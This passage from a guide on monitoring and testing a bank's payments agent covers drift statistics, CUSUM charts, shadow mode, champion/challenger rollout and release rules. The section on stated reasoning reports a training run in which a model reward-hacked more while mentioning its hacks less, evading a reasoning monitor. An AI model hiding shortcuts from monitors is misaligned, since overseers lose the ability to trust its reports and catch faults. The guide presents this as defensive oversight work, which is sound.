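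index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By custom, lenders treat a value below 0.1 as stable, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and treat anything higher as a major change. The bank can apply the same formula to the agent's actions. Suppose it draws 5,000 customer cases at random and sorts them by the agent's main action:

| Main action | Baseline | Now | Contribution to the index |
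|---|---|---|---|
| Look something up | 60% | 55% | 0.0044 |
| Refund | 25% | 33% | 0.0222 |
| Escalate to a person | 10% | 6% | 0.0204 |
| Close the case | 5% | 6% | 0.0018 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0488 |

The index is about 0.05, half the level at which a lender would start to investigate. But the agent now sends 40% fewer cases to a person, and it may be paying refunds that staff would have refused.

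A direct test of the escalation rate clearly detects the change. At the old rate, the bank would expect 500 escalations in 5,000 cases, with a standard error of about 21. It finds 300, more than nine standard errors lower.

The index misses this partly because its formula doesn't weight actions by importance. The customary levels are also the same regardless of the number of cases. With 5,000 cases, an unchanged agent would produce an index of about 0.0006 on average, so 0.05 is about 80 times what chance would give. With only 60 cases, chance alone would produce about 0.05.

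du Pisanie and colleagues consider such rules of thumb hard to justify statistically, but they also describe the opposite problem with significance tests. In a large sample, almost any difference is significant. In 5,000 cases, a fall in escalations from 10% to 8.7% is three standard errors, though it may not matter to anyone. A sensible alarm therefore requires a change that is both too large for chance and large enough to matter, such as a fifth of the normal rate.

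Jensen-Shannon divergence is another common measure. It compares the old and new shares with the average of the two. If q is an action's old share, p its new share and m the average of p and q, then:

divergence = ½ × sum of p ln(p/m) + ½ × sum of q ln(q/m)

The result is 0 when the mixes are identical and 0.69 when they have nothing in common. It has one practical advantage. If the agent uses a tool that it never used in the baseline period, the stability index becomes infinite, while the divergence stays finite. But the divergence in this example is only 0.006, so it hides the fall in escalations just as well. (For small changes it is about an eighth of the stability index, so the lenders' alert levels do not carry over.)

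The bank should instead decide in advance which rates matter and test each one directly. For the payments agent, these would include the share of cases sent to a person, refunds made without a search, refunds made soon after a change of payout details, and requests that the enforcement point refuses. The index is still worth computing as a backup, because it may detect a large change that nobody thought to list.

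### Add up small changes with a CUSUM chart

A daily test can miss a small, lasting change because no single day looks unusual. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends treating the agent's record as a continuous stream and checking it for a lasting change in behaviour. One of the oldest methods for this is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

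Suppose the enforcement point refuses 16 refund requests on an average day because the agent asked for more than the original charge. The standard deviation is 4. These refusals cost nothing, but a rise to 20 would suggest that the agent is misreading more amounts, including some that are small enough to pass. The chart works like this:

1. Take the midpoint between the normal level and the level to detect, here 18.
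2. Start a running total at 0.
3. Each day, add the day's count and subtract 18.
4. If the total falls below 0, set it back to 0.
5. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, here 20.

| Day | Refusals | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 + 17 − 18 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 0 + 21 − 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 + 14 − 18 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 + 20 − 18 | 2 |
| 5 | 22 | 2 + 22 − 18 | 6 |
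| 6 | 19 | 6 + 19 − 18 | 7 |
| 7 | 24 | 7 + 24 − 18 | 13 |
| 8 | 21 | 13 + 21 − 18 | 16 |
| 9 | 23 | 16 + 23 − 18 | 21, alarm |

No day in the table has more than 24 refusals, so an alarm set at three standard deviations (above 28) would not have gone off. If the average rises permanently to 20, that single-day alarm takes about a month to go off, while the CUSUM chart takes 10 or 11 days. The chart also causes fewer false alarms, about one every two years instead of one every 15 months.

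These figures assume that refusals occur independently. But one shop with a confusing receipt could cause ten refusals in an afternoon, and Xie stresses that interactions with a language model depend on what came before. The bank should therefore estimate the normal spread from its own past days, compare each day with the same day of the week, and set the threshold by replaying several quiet months.

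False alarms add up when the bank watches many rates. If it checks 50 rates a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 15 false alarms a month (50 × 1% × 30). If real problems occur once a quarter, staff will investigate about 45 false alarms for each real one and will probably stop taking alerts seriously.

Raising the CUSUM threshold from 20 to 24 reduces false alarms to about one every five years per chart, or roughly one a month across 50 charts. The chart then takes about two days longer to detect the rise from 16 to 20. This delay does little harm for refusals, because the enforcement point has already stopped the payment. For skipped searches, it means more wrong payments, so the bank might accept more false alarms there.

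### Keep a separate baseline for each goal

An agent's mix of actions can change because it receives different work. If a shop collapses and thousands of customers claim refunds, the share of refunds rises even though the agent treats each claim as before. MI9, the framework from Wang and colleagues at Barclays, therefore keeps a separate baseline for each goal the agent pursues. It uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the order and frequency of the agent's actions with that baseline, and a rank test (the Mann-Whitney U test) to compare quantities such as response times.

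In the MI9 example, a trading agent's goal is still "portfolio optimization", but its position sizes keep departing from the baseline. This triggers an alert, which leads to closer monitoring and tighter position limits until a person reviews the case. If the agent's goal had changed, MI9 would have checked the new goal against the agent's behaviour and outside information before adopting a new baseline.

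The payments bank should probably not let the agent decide what the goal of each case is. A faulty agent could label a disputed charge as a routine enquiry, and the case would then count towards the wrong baseline. It is safer to sort cases with a simple classifier that receives only the customer's original message, as long as the bank keeps the classifier fixed.

Separate baselines also leave fewer cases in each group. If the bank divides its 5,000 cases equally among 20 goals, each has 250. A fall in escalations from 10% to 6% within one goal is then only about two standard errors, compared with about nine across all 5,000 cases. Four or five broad goals are probably enough to start with. For a new goal with little history, MI9 uses the baseline of a similar goal or starts with cautious thresholds.

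MI9 also adjusts its thresholds to past variation, which is riskier because the thresholds widen if the agent becomes steadily more erratic. The bank can prevent this by calculating the thresholds from a fixed, approved period. Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for drift detection in their main results, so this part of MI9 is a reasonable design without evidence of how well it works.

### Monitor the agent's stated reasoning

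Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes monitoring this text for drift. It describes a credit agent that keeps approving 73% of applications but starts to do so for different reasons, which an attacker might exploit. The approval rate would not reveal the change.

Their method works as follows:

1. Collect at least 500 reasoning texts for the riskiest agents, and have people confirm that at least 10% of them show acceptable reasoning.
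2. Convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the vectors to get a baseline.
3. Average the vectors of the latest 100 live cases in the same way.
4. Calculate the drift as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 0 if they point in the same direction.
5. Compare the drift with a threshold that an unchanged agent would exceed only 5% of the time.

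To set the threshold, Narayanan and Nagaraj repeatedly draw 500 and 100 texts from the approved set and measure the drift between them. The matching sample sizes matter because when they instead split the approved texts into two equal halves, the threshold was so low that it flagged unchanged high-risk agents about 90% of the time.

If drift is slightly above the threshold, a person reviews the agent while it keeps working. If drift exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or a review of a high-risk agent takes longer than two days, the framework suspends the agent and blocks every agent that depends on its output. It also suspends an agent whenever the supplier changes the model, until the firm has built a new baseline.

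The method's only test used artificial vectors and no language model. The method flagged all 7 agents with injected drift and none of the 10 without it. But the drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the test doesn't show whether the method can detect small changes. The settings also wouldn't suit the payments agent. Its 10,000 daily payments fill 100 separate windows of 100 cases, and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about five of those windows every day even without drift. Averaging also hides rare faults, since one bad case in 100 barely moves the average.

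A deeper problem is that written reasoning may omit what led to the action. Narayanan and Nagaraj accept this and treat drift in the reasoning as a reason to investigate, not as proof of what the model computed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shows how large the omission can become. It analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning.

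Over the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to mention them less.

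This is a serious weakness for *Recursive Governance*, because its procedure for a new model could hide the problem. If a supplier releases a model that has learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, the bank builds a new baseline from that model's texts, so the monitor treats the omission as normal and measures no drift. The 10% human check would not help if the reviewers read only the reasoning. They should compare it with the tool calls, for example to see whether the agent made a search that it mentions. The bank should also avoid rewording the agent's instructions just to stop the monitor's alerts, since that may teach developers to hide signs of a problem.

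Stated reasoning is still worth monitoring when the bank can get it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning can catch reward hacking in coding tasks far better than watching its actions and outputs alone, even when a weaker model does the reading. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that evaluations find most current frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. It also found that correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. When other training has made a model's reasoning less informative to a monitor, the training described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) can substantially reverse the loss. A bank that uses a closed model depends on its supplier to do this training.

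Models may also produce less readable reasoning in future. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. Marcus (2026) warns in *Red Alert* that such techniques may make monitoring difficult or impossible. A bank should therefore investigate when a model's reasoning looks unusual, but never close an investigation just because the reasoning looks normal. It should rely mainly on tool calls and outcomes, which it can record without depending on the model's account.

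### Treat the "Agent Drift" figures as assumptions

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that systems that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable systems after a similar number of interactions. The drifted systems also needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable systems. In financial analysis, 53.2% of systems had drifted within 500 interactions.

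All of these figures come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, 289 of them in financial analysis, rather than from measurements of working agents. The paper's limitations section is misleading because it refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months, which are also simulated. The results follow from assumptions about how agents get worse, so a bank cannot use them to estimate how often its own agent will drift.

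The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath identifies drift with an index of 12 measures that includes the rate of human intervention, and then finds that drifting systems need more intervention. Like the stability index, this index can miss a large fall in a single measure. Human intervention has a weight of only about 0.07, so if its score fell from perfect to zero, an index of 0.94 would drop only to 0.87, which is still above the alert level of 0.75.

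Rath's explanation for drift is more useful than the numbers. An agent's earlier outputs become part of its later inputs, so small errors could compound. The bank can test this on its own traces by comparing long cases with short ones of the same type. If the agent starts each refund case with no memory of earlier ones, this kind of drift is unlikely to build up across cases.

### Find the cause and tighten the limits

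Someone needs to be responsible for each alarm, which at the invented bank could be an analyst who did not build the agent, with a deputy for nights and weekends. The analyst first checks whether the logging has changed, because a renamed field in the log can make escalations seem to disappear. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that stability measures cannot distinguish a real change from a change in how the firm measures something.

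The next step is to separate a change in customers from a change in the agent. Suppose the analyst divides the cases behind the fall in escalations into two types:

| Type of case | Share of cases, before and now | Sent to a person, before and now |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed charges | 20%, 16% | 30%, 16.5% |
| All others | 80%, 84% | 5%, 4% |
| Total | 100%, 100% | 10%, 6% |

If the agent had treated each type as before, the new mix of customers would have produced an escalation rate of 16% × 30% + 84% × 5%, or 9%. The change in mix therefore accounts for one of the four points, and the change in how the agent treats similar cases accounts for the other three. The analyst then checks the latest run of the fixed test cases. If escalations have fallen there too, the agent or something it depends on has changed. If they haven't, the disputed charges themselves may have changed in a way that the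 two types do not capture, and someone has to read a sample of them.

A change in customers can be just as urgent, because the new cases may come from fraudsters and the risk score may no longer be accurate for them. Xie notes that a firm may have to suspend its old calibration guarantees after such a break and rebuild them. Until they are rebuilt, the bank should not rely on its 0.4% and 7.7% thresholds for the affected cases.

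The bank should write down in advance when limits tighten, because a manager with a backlog will be inclined to wait for more data. The rules might look like this:

| Alarm | At once | If nobody has explained it |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual mix of cases or actions, with no link to wrong payments | The analyst investigates | After two working days, lower the refund limit for the affected type |
| More skipped searches, or fewer disputed charges sent to a person | Lower the refund limit for the affected type | After one day, remove the payment tool for that type |
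| Several wrong payments with the same apparent cause | Remove the payment tool | Keep it off |

The deadlines follow the idea in *Recursive Governance* that an unresolved review should lead to a stricter limit instead of lapsing. Tightening the limit only for the affected type of case matters because the three reviewers can handle only about 60 more payments a day. Lowering it for every refund could add hundreds of payments to the queue, and reviewers would probably start to approve them without reading. For the affected type, the bank can also delay payments until the next morning, which gives the analyst time without adding to the reviewers' work.

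After the analyst has looked for the cause, someone has to decide whether the baseline should change. If the agent now escalates fewer cases because the bank gave it a better policy document, 6% may be the right new baseline. If nobody can explain the fall, the bank should keep the old baseline and leave the alarm open, even if the rate has been steady at 6% for a month.

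## Try a new version beside the old one

The bank will eventually change the agent on purpose, perhaps to fix a fault or because the supplier is retiring the model. Fixed test cases can show how the new version handles familiar requests, but not how customers, fraudsters and the bank's own systems will respond to it. Lenders had a similar problem with new scorecards and collection policies, so they tried each one on a small share of customers first.

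### How lenders developed the method

*Experiments in a Credit Card Center* (Klingel and Press, 1976) described how designed experiments had helped guide the management of a large company's card business. GE Capital, which ran a consumer credit business of more than $12 billion, later tested software against its own debt collection managers. The software, PAYMENT, decided whether a customer who had fallen behind got a taped message, a live call or no contact. According to a Drexel University article, *quiet revolution debt collection*, the managers handled some accounts by instinct while PAYMENT handled others. After a few months, PAYMENT had recovered 7% more debt, and its lead was about 9% after counting the money saved by contacting fewer people.

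The method later became routine. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a March 2007 examination manual, describes software that lets a bank test a challenger strategy on some of its card accounts and keep the champion on the rest. One such product, FICO's TRIAD, dates from the mid-1980s. FICO explains in *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* that challengers usually get less than 10% of the traffic, which limits the harm a bad one can do. Taylor adds in *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control* that the software should choose the challenger's customers at random. Otherwise a manager could give a favoured challenger the customers who were going to pay anyway.

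A lender's challenger typically differs from the champion in one respect, such as a lower cutoff score, while a new agent version may combine a new model with instructions rewritten to suit it. Abbas and colleagues argue for comparing whole deployed systems, because a good model still gives wrong answers if another part supplies stale evidence. The bank should therefore test the complete version it intends to release, including the guardrails. If that version does badly, the bank can change one part at a time to find out why.

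The other difference is that a scorecard gives one answer to one application, while an agent's actions change the case it is handling. The payments agent may ask the customer a question, and her reply affects everything it does next, so two versions that treat her first message differently are soon handling different cases.

### Lenders see repayment only for approved loans

Even a single decision can prevent a lender from seeing how the alternative would have turned out. Suppose a lender's champion scorecard approved 6,000 of 10,000 past applicants. A challenger would also approve 6,000, but would replace 500 of those applicants with 500 the champion rejected. The lender knows how many of the 500 it would drop defaulted, but it has no repayment record for the 500 it would add, because it never lent to them. If it assumes they would have repaid as well as approved customers with similar scores,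 it will probably be too optimistic, since there may have been good reasons to reject them.

The only direct way to find out is to lend to some of them. Jennings's *In a changing market, use decision strategies to learn* describes challengers that lenders design to gather data through "controlled variation".

The payments bank has the same gap in its records. It eventually learns which refunds it paid wrongly, but rarely learns which refunds it refused were legitimate. Past records are therefore better for testing a stricter version than a more generous one.

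### The four stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | What customers are exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Decisions on cases whose outcomes the bank already knows | Replies to questions that nobody asked at the time | Nothing, if the test copy is secure |
| Shadow mode | Decisions on today's cases and today's fraud | How people and systems would have responded | Nothing, if no action can leave |
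| Limited live test | Real responses and outcomes | Most rare faults, and the effects of full volume | Possible mistakes for a small share |
| Wider release | Full queues, full load and fraudsters' reactions | How the old version would have done, once nobody runs it | Possible mistakes for most customers |

### Replay past cases

Replay lets the bank choose which cases to test. At ten harmful payments a day, collecting 500 of them in shadow mode would take 50 days, while the bank can take 500 known harmful payments from its files and replay them overnight.

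The textbook *Credit Risk Scorecards* recommends a "what-if" analysis before a lender uses a challenger. The analysis estimates whether the challenger will beat the champion and how many accounts will fall into each outcome. For the payments agent, the second estimate shows how much work the new version would create for reviewers.

The software also needs a rule for when the challenger departs from the recorded case. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, built a replay tool that reuses recorded tool results. Where the recording and the available tools point to a single tool, it makes the model call that one. At the 95th percentile, replayed sessions used no more than 1.18 times the recorded input, while fresh runs of the agents reached 4.98 times. Replay is this steady because it keeps the model close to the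 recorded path. That suited the researchers, who were measuring server load, but it would hide the kind of fault the bank is looking for. A challenger that would otherwise skip the search for the shop's refund would appear to make it, because the replay tool had forced the call.

The bank should let the challenger choose its own tool calls. If it looks up something the champion didn't, the test software can query a copy of the ledger as it stood on that day. If it asks the customer a question, the replay has to stop there.

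### Run the challenger in shadow mode

For the sofa refund, shadow mode works like this:

1. The bank's software sends the customer's message to both versions.
2. Both look up the charges, but the challenger uses a snapshot from before the champion acted. Otherwise it might find the champion's £2,000 refund in the ledger and refuse to pay a second one.
3. The champion's payment request goes to the enforcement point as usual. The challenger's request goes only to a log.
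4. The software compares the two requests, including the amount and the receiving account.

The worst mistake here would be to pay twice. To prevent this, the challenger should have no password or key for the payment system, the messaging system or anything else that changes a record. Labelling its requests as tests is not enough, because a developer may forget to check the label. Before the first run, the bank should try to make a payment from the shadow system and confirm that the payment fails.

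Shadow requests can also interfere with real ones. If the challenger's £2,000 counts towards the customer's daily total of £4,000, or uses up the one refund allowed per charge, the enforcement point may hold or refuse the real refund. The shadow system therefore needs its own counters.

The main weakness of shadow mode appears when the two versions act differently. Suppose the champion refunds the £2,000 and the challenger asks for a photo of the receipt. The customer never receives the request. She might have sent the photo within a minute, complained, or given up on money that was hers. A fraudster might have sent a forgery, which the challenger might or might not have accepted. Her actual next message is "Thanks, it's arrived", which makes no sense as a reply to the challenger's question. Anything the challenger does after that point is evidence about a conversation that never happened,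 so the bank should stop scoring the case there. (A second language model could play the customer, but the result would then depend on how realistic that model is.)

The two versions are harder to compare in long cases. If they have a 3% chance of diverging at each step, 81% of seven-step cases stay comparable to the end, but only 30% of 40-step cases do. The cases that stay comparable are also the ones in which the new version makes the least difference.

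### Measure how often the versions disagree

The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which the two versions reach different types of outcome. A day of shadow mode might produce these results:

| | Challenger pays | Challenger escalates | Challenger refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion pays | 9,450 | 110 | 40 |
| Champion escalates | 60 | 190 | 10 |
| Champion refuses | 30 | 10 | 100 |

The versions disagree on 260 of the 10,000 cases, or 2.6%. Comparing only the totals would miss most of these disagreements, because the champion pays 9,600 refunds and the challenger would pay 9,540, a difference of 60.

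Some of the disagreement is noise, which the bank can measure by running a second copy of the champion in shadow mode. If the two copies disagree on 1.4% of cases, roughly half of the 260 disagreements may not be caused by the new version.

The rate also doesn't show which version is right, so people have to read some of the cases. Lenders have done this with swap sets, the applications on which two scores disagree. Equifax describes lenders that referred these applications to staff during a change in credit reporting, to learn why the scores differed and which combination worked best. The referrals temporarily added to their manual work.

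The bank can start by reviewing the 90 cases in which only the challenger would pay, because these are the payments the new version would add. At 5 minutes each, they fill one reviewer's 7.5 hours. The bank will need an extra reviewer, since its three reviewers are busy with real payments.

In another 150 cases, only the champion paid. The bank actually made these payments, so it will learn within weeks which were wrong. A random sample of 30 gives an earlier estimate. If 24 of the 30 look legitimate, the new version would delay or refuse about 120 good refunds a day. The bank can review a smaller share of the remaining 20 cases. Reviewers should see the facts of each case and then the two proposed outcomes in random order, without knowing which version produced which, or they may favour the one their manager wants to release.

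The challenger can be unsafe even when the disagreement rate is low, because both versions may make the same mistake, or both may make a payment but send it to different accounts.

### Let the challenger act on a few customers

In a limited live test, the challenger gets real replies for the first time. The bank might start with 1% of customers, or about 100 payments a day.

A firm testing a new version beside the old one should randomly assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. If a customer's messages could go to either version, one might promise a refund that the other refuses an hour later. A fraudster could also keep opening new cases until the more generous version answered. Software can calculate the assignment from the customer's identifier and a secret number, so each customer always gets the same version. People who share an account should also get the same version.

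This design is inefficient when the versions mostly agree. At a disagreement rate of 2.6%, they would treat only two or three of the 100 daily payments differently. *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies* proposes that marketers randomly assign the actions themselves instead. They can then use one experiment to evaluate any policy for choosing between those actions. This works for discounts and letters because any customer can safely receive any of them. A bank can't refuse valid refunds at random, but it could use the idea for harmless choices, such as which of two messages to send to explain a delay.

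The enforcement point should cap what the challenger can do. With limits of £250 a payment and 100 payments a day, the bank can lose at most £25,000 a day, even if every payment is wrong. But the test then contains no £2,000 refunds, which are the typical harmful ones. If the challenger starts well, the bank could raise the payment limit to £2,500 and add a daily total of £50,000. If the challenger requests more than its limit, the request should go to staff, not to the champion, so that the customer doesn't change versions halfway through a case. The bank should also compare both versions on the same kinds of case, so if the test leaves out large refunds, the champion's results should too.

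Lenders wait a long time for results. *Credit Card Lending*, part of the Comptroller's Handbook, gives six to eight months as a reasonable period before revalidating a card scoring model. The payments bank can learn faster because most wrong refunds are discovered within four weeks, but harmful payments are rare. At 100 payments a day, there will be only about one every ten days. In the first days, the bank will mainly learn about common problems, such as confusing messages or a tool that times out.

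Customers in the test did not choose to take part, so the bank should try a new version on them only if it has good reason to think it is at least as good as the old one. They need the same access to a person and the same right to appeal as everyone else, and the bank should correct the new version's mistakes at its own cost. It should also compare refusals and delays across groups of customers. The Comptroller's Handbook warns that a policy a lender applies equally to everyone can still disproportionately harm a protected group. For example, a version that asks for photos of receipts may work badly for blind customers.

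It is better to include vulnerable customers in the trial and have staff check the challenger's decisions before they take effect. If a firm leaves these customers out to protect them, the version they get at full release will not have been tried on people like them.

### Widen the release in steps

If the results hold up, the bank can raise the share to 5%, then 20%, then 50%, pausing at each step because some problems appear only at higher volume. In the table above, the challenger escalates 310 cases a day and the champion 260. That difference adds only one case every two days during the 1% test, which nobody will notice, but at full release it adds 50 a day and uses up nearly all the room left in the reviewers' queue.

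Server capacity can also surprise a bank that runs the model itself. When Gretz and colleagues prepared four large models for release, they estimated the best number of simultaneous sessions from public records of agent traffic. On traffic captured from the target models, the best number was about half that, and the servers did about 60% as much work.

The bank should keep perhaps 5% of customers on the champion for a few weeks after it moves the rest to the new version. Without that comparison group, it could not tell whether a rise in complaints came from the new version or from a bad month for furniture deliveries.

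### Why small edits need testing too

All this may look excessive for a reworded instruction. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested that assumption with two small open models. One of the changes was to add general rules of good practice to the end of the prompt. Each task had 30 cases, and the table shows how many the models passed before and after:

| Task | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3 |
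|---|---|---|
| Extract data in a fixed format | 4, then 22 | 0, then 2 |
| Answer questions from documents, with citations | 26, then 9 | 19, then 22 |
| Follow instructions about format and refusals | 20, then 17 | 20, then 20 |

The same rules made Qwen much better at one task and much worse at another, while Llama changed little. Across all three tasks, Qwen passed 50 of 90 cases before the rules were added and 48 after, so a team that looked only at the total would have seen almost no change. Commey also tried guidance written to avoid conflict with the task. Qwen's score on the document questions still fell from 26 to 21, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

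The experiment used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran each case once. The document test checked for citation marks and expected words, so some of Qwen's failures may have been missing citations rather than wrong answers. Larger current models are probably less sensitive to added rules. But the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, and a developer could not have predicted it from the rules that were added.

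### Decide which changes need the full procedure

Many banks already test changes to their software code, but that process can miss changes to an agent. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that an edited prompt template or a different way of retrieving documents can alter behaviour while the application's own code stays the same, just as a supplier's update can. The bank can record a fingerprint of everything that makes up the agent version, and require someone to classify the change whenever the fingerprint differs:

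| Change | Procedure |
|---|---|
| New model, new tool or wider powers | All four stages |
| Reworded instructions, a new refund policy, or new software for running the same model | Replay and shadow mode, then a live test if the versions disagree more than two copies of the champion do |
| A change by the supplier without notice | Lower the agent's limits, then all four stages |
| A correction with no intended effect, such as a spelling mistake in a policy document | The fixed test cases |
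| An urgent cut in the agent's powers | Apply it at once and test it afterwards |

Ten edits in a row that each change 0.5% of outcomes could together change up to 5%, even though no single edit looks important. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the last one that went through all four stages, as well as with the one it replaces.

### Knight Capital, and why to rehearse the rollback

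Staging alone does not make a release safe. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a staged release, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

From 27 July, Knight installed new order-routing software on its servers over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting it.

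When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg when it received the marker, and kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set these emails up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff could watch the position grow on a screen that didn't display the limit. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under the market access rule.

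Knight's attempt at a rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working. The old software had been harmless until orders began carrying the reused marker. Those orders kept arriving, and now they set off Power Peg on the seven servers as well.

The same could happen to the payments agent. Suppose the new version saves "receipt requested" in the case notes, and the old version treats any note about a receipt as proof that the customer sent one. After a rollback, the old version would pay every customer who was still looking for the receipt. The bank should therefore stop payments from the new version first, and only then bring back the old one:

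1. The enforcement point refuses all payment requests from the challenger and cancels its unused approvals.
2. Staff take over its open cases, or the champion restarts them from the bank's original records, without the challenger's notes.
3. A second person confirms which version every server is running.
4. The champion takes new cases under low limits until staff have checked the first results.

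The enforcement point can also guard against a forgotten server. It has a record of which version each customer should have, so it can refuse a payment request from any other version.

The bank should rehearse all of this before the limited live test begins, using copies of current requests and half-finished cases that the challenger has already worked on. A rehearsal with last month's requests would not have revealed the fault at Knight.

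## Decide whether the new version may replace the old one

The bank should decide before the limited live test which results would let the challenger replace the champion. By the end of the test, the developers will have spent months on the new version and will want to release it. If the bank measures twenty things, one or two will probably have improved by chance.

### Write the decision rule first

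*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether a new version may replace the old one. Each test has success measures, which should improve, and "guardrail" measures, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. These guardrails are statistics, not runtime checks. For example, a change meant to increase music listening must not reduce podcast listening by more than the margin. Spotify also checks for any clear deterioration and for faults in the test itself.

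The payments bank might write this:

| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Main measure | The challenger settles more cases correctly at first contact |
| Hard limits | The test stops after any payment to a sanctioned person, any payment that bypasses the enforcement point, or £30,000 of losses |
| Harmful requests | At most 22 in the first 16,000 challenger payments |
| Customer groups | No group on a list written beforehand does clearly worse |
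| Validity | About 5% of customers had the challenger, and the records are complete |
| Signatures | The executive who answers for payments, and a reviewer independent of the developers |

The third row counts harmful payments that the challenger requests, even if a later check stops them. This gives the bank about four times as much data as counting only the harmful payments that go out.

It also sets a margin, because a very small test will rarely find a significant difference, however bad the challenger is. The bank assumes that the challenger is more harmful than the margin allows until the data show otherwise. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez (2023), in *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis*, note that side effects or feasibility can justify accepting a somewhat less effective treatment.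 The bank's margin is 0.1 percentage points, which means it is prepared to risk almost ten more harmful requests a day. That might be reasonable if the old model is about to become unavailable, but probably not if the new one is only slightly cheaper. The executive has to decide whether the risk is justified, because statistics cannot settle that.

Schultzberg and colleagues show that when a version must pass every test, adding guardrail measures raises the risk of rejecting a good version but not the risk of approving a bad one. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. To raise that to 80%, it would need about a 96% chance of passing each test.

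The validity check can reveal faults that would make the other results meaningless. If the bank assigns 5% of 200,000 customers to the challenger, the challenger's results should cover about 10,000 customers. If they cover only 9,500, the gap is five standard deviations, so something has gone wrong. Perhaps the software loses the record whenever the challenger crashes, which would hide the challenger's worst cases.

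Missing evidence should never count as a pass. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from documents. The gate can promote a version, block it, send it to a person or declare it "not evaluable", and a case without evidence can never lead to promotion.

Either signatory should be able to reject a version that passes, since the rule cannot cover every case. Approving a version that fails should require a separate written exception with an end date.

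### What a clean record proves

Suppose staff review 3,000 of the challenger's shadow-mode cases and find no harmful action. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which equals 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This is the "rule of three": after n cases without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n.

The payments agent's champion has a rate of 0.1%, so the clean record suggests that the challenger is no worse. However, the challenger could still request ten harmful payments a day. Showing that its rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 clean cases.

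The result also depends on how carefully staff looked for harmful actions, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out for drug trials. If they recognise only 80% of harmful actions, the limit rises to 0.125%. Shadow mode also leaves out anything that would have happened after a customer replied to the challenger.

### How long it takes to detect a doubling

In the live test, the bank wants to know whether the challenger has raised the rate of harmful requests from 0.1% to 0.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions* gives a standard formula for groups of unequal size:

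n = [p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₂(1 − p₂)] × [(1.96 + 0.84)/(p₂ − p₁)]²

Here n is the number of challenger payments, p₁ is the champion's rate, p₂ is the challenger's rate, and k is the number of champion payments for each challenger payment. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the challenger handles 5% of payments, k is 19 and n is about 16,000. At 500 challenger payments a day, that takes 32 days.

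The share of traffic changes the duration much more than the harm:

| Challenger's share | Challenger payments needed | Days | Extra harmful requests if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,700 | 157 | 16 |
| 5% | 16,100 | 32 | 16 |
| 50% | 23,500 | 5 | 24 |

After full release, the same fault would cause 10 extra harmful requests a day, so the entire 5% test does less harm than two days of full release. If the bank's checks stop about three quarters of harmful requests, as in the earlier example, the test adds about £8,000 in losses.

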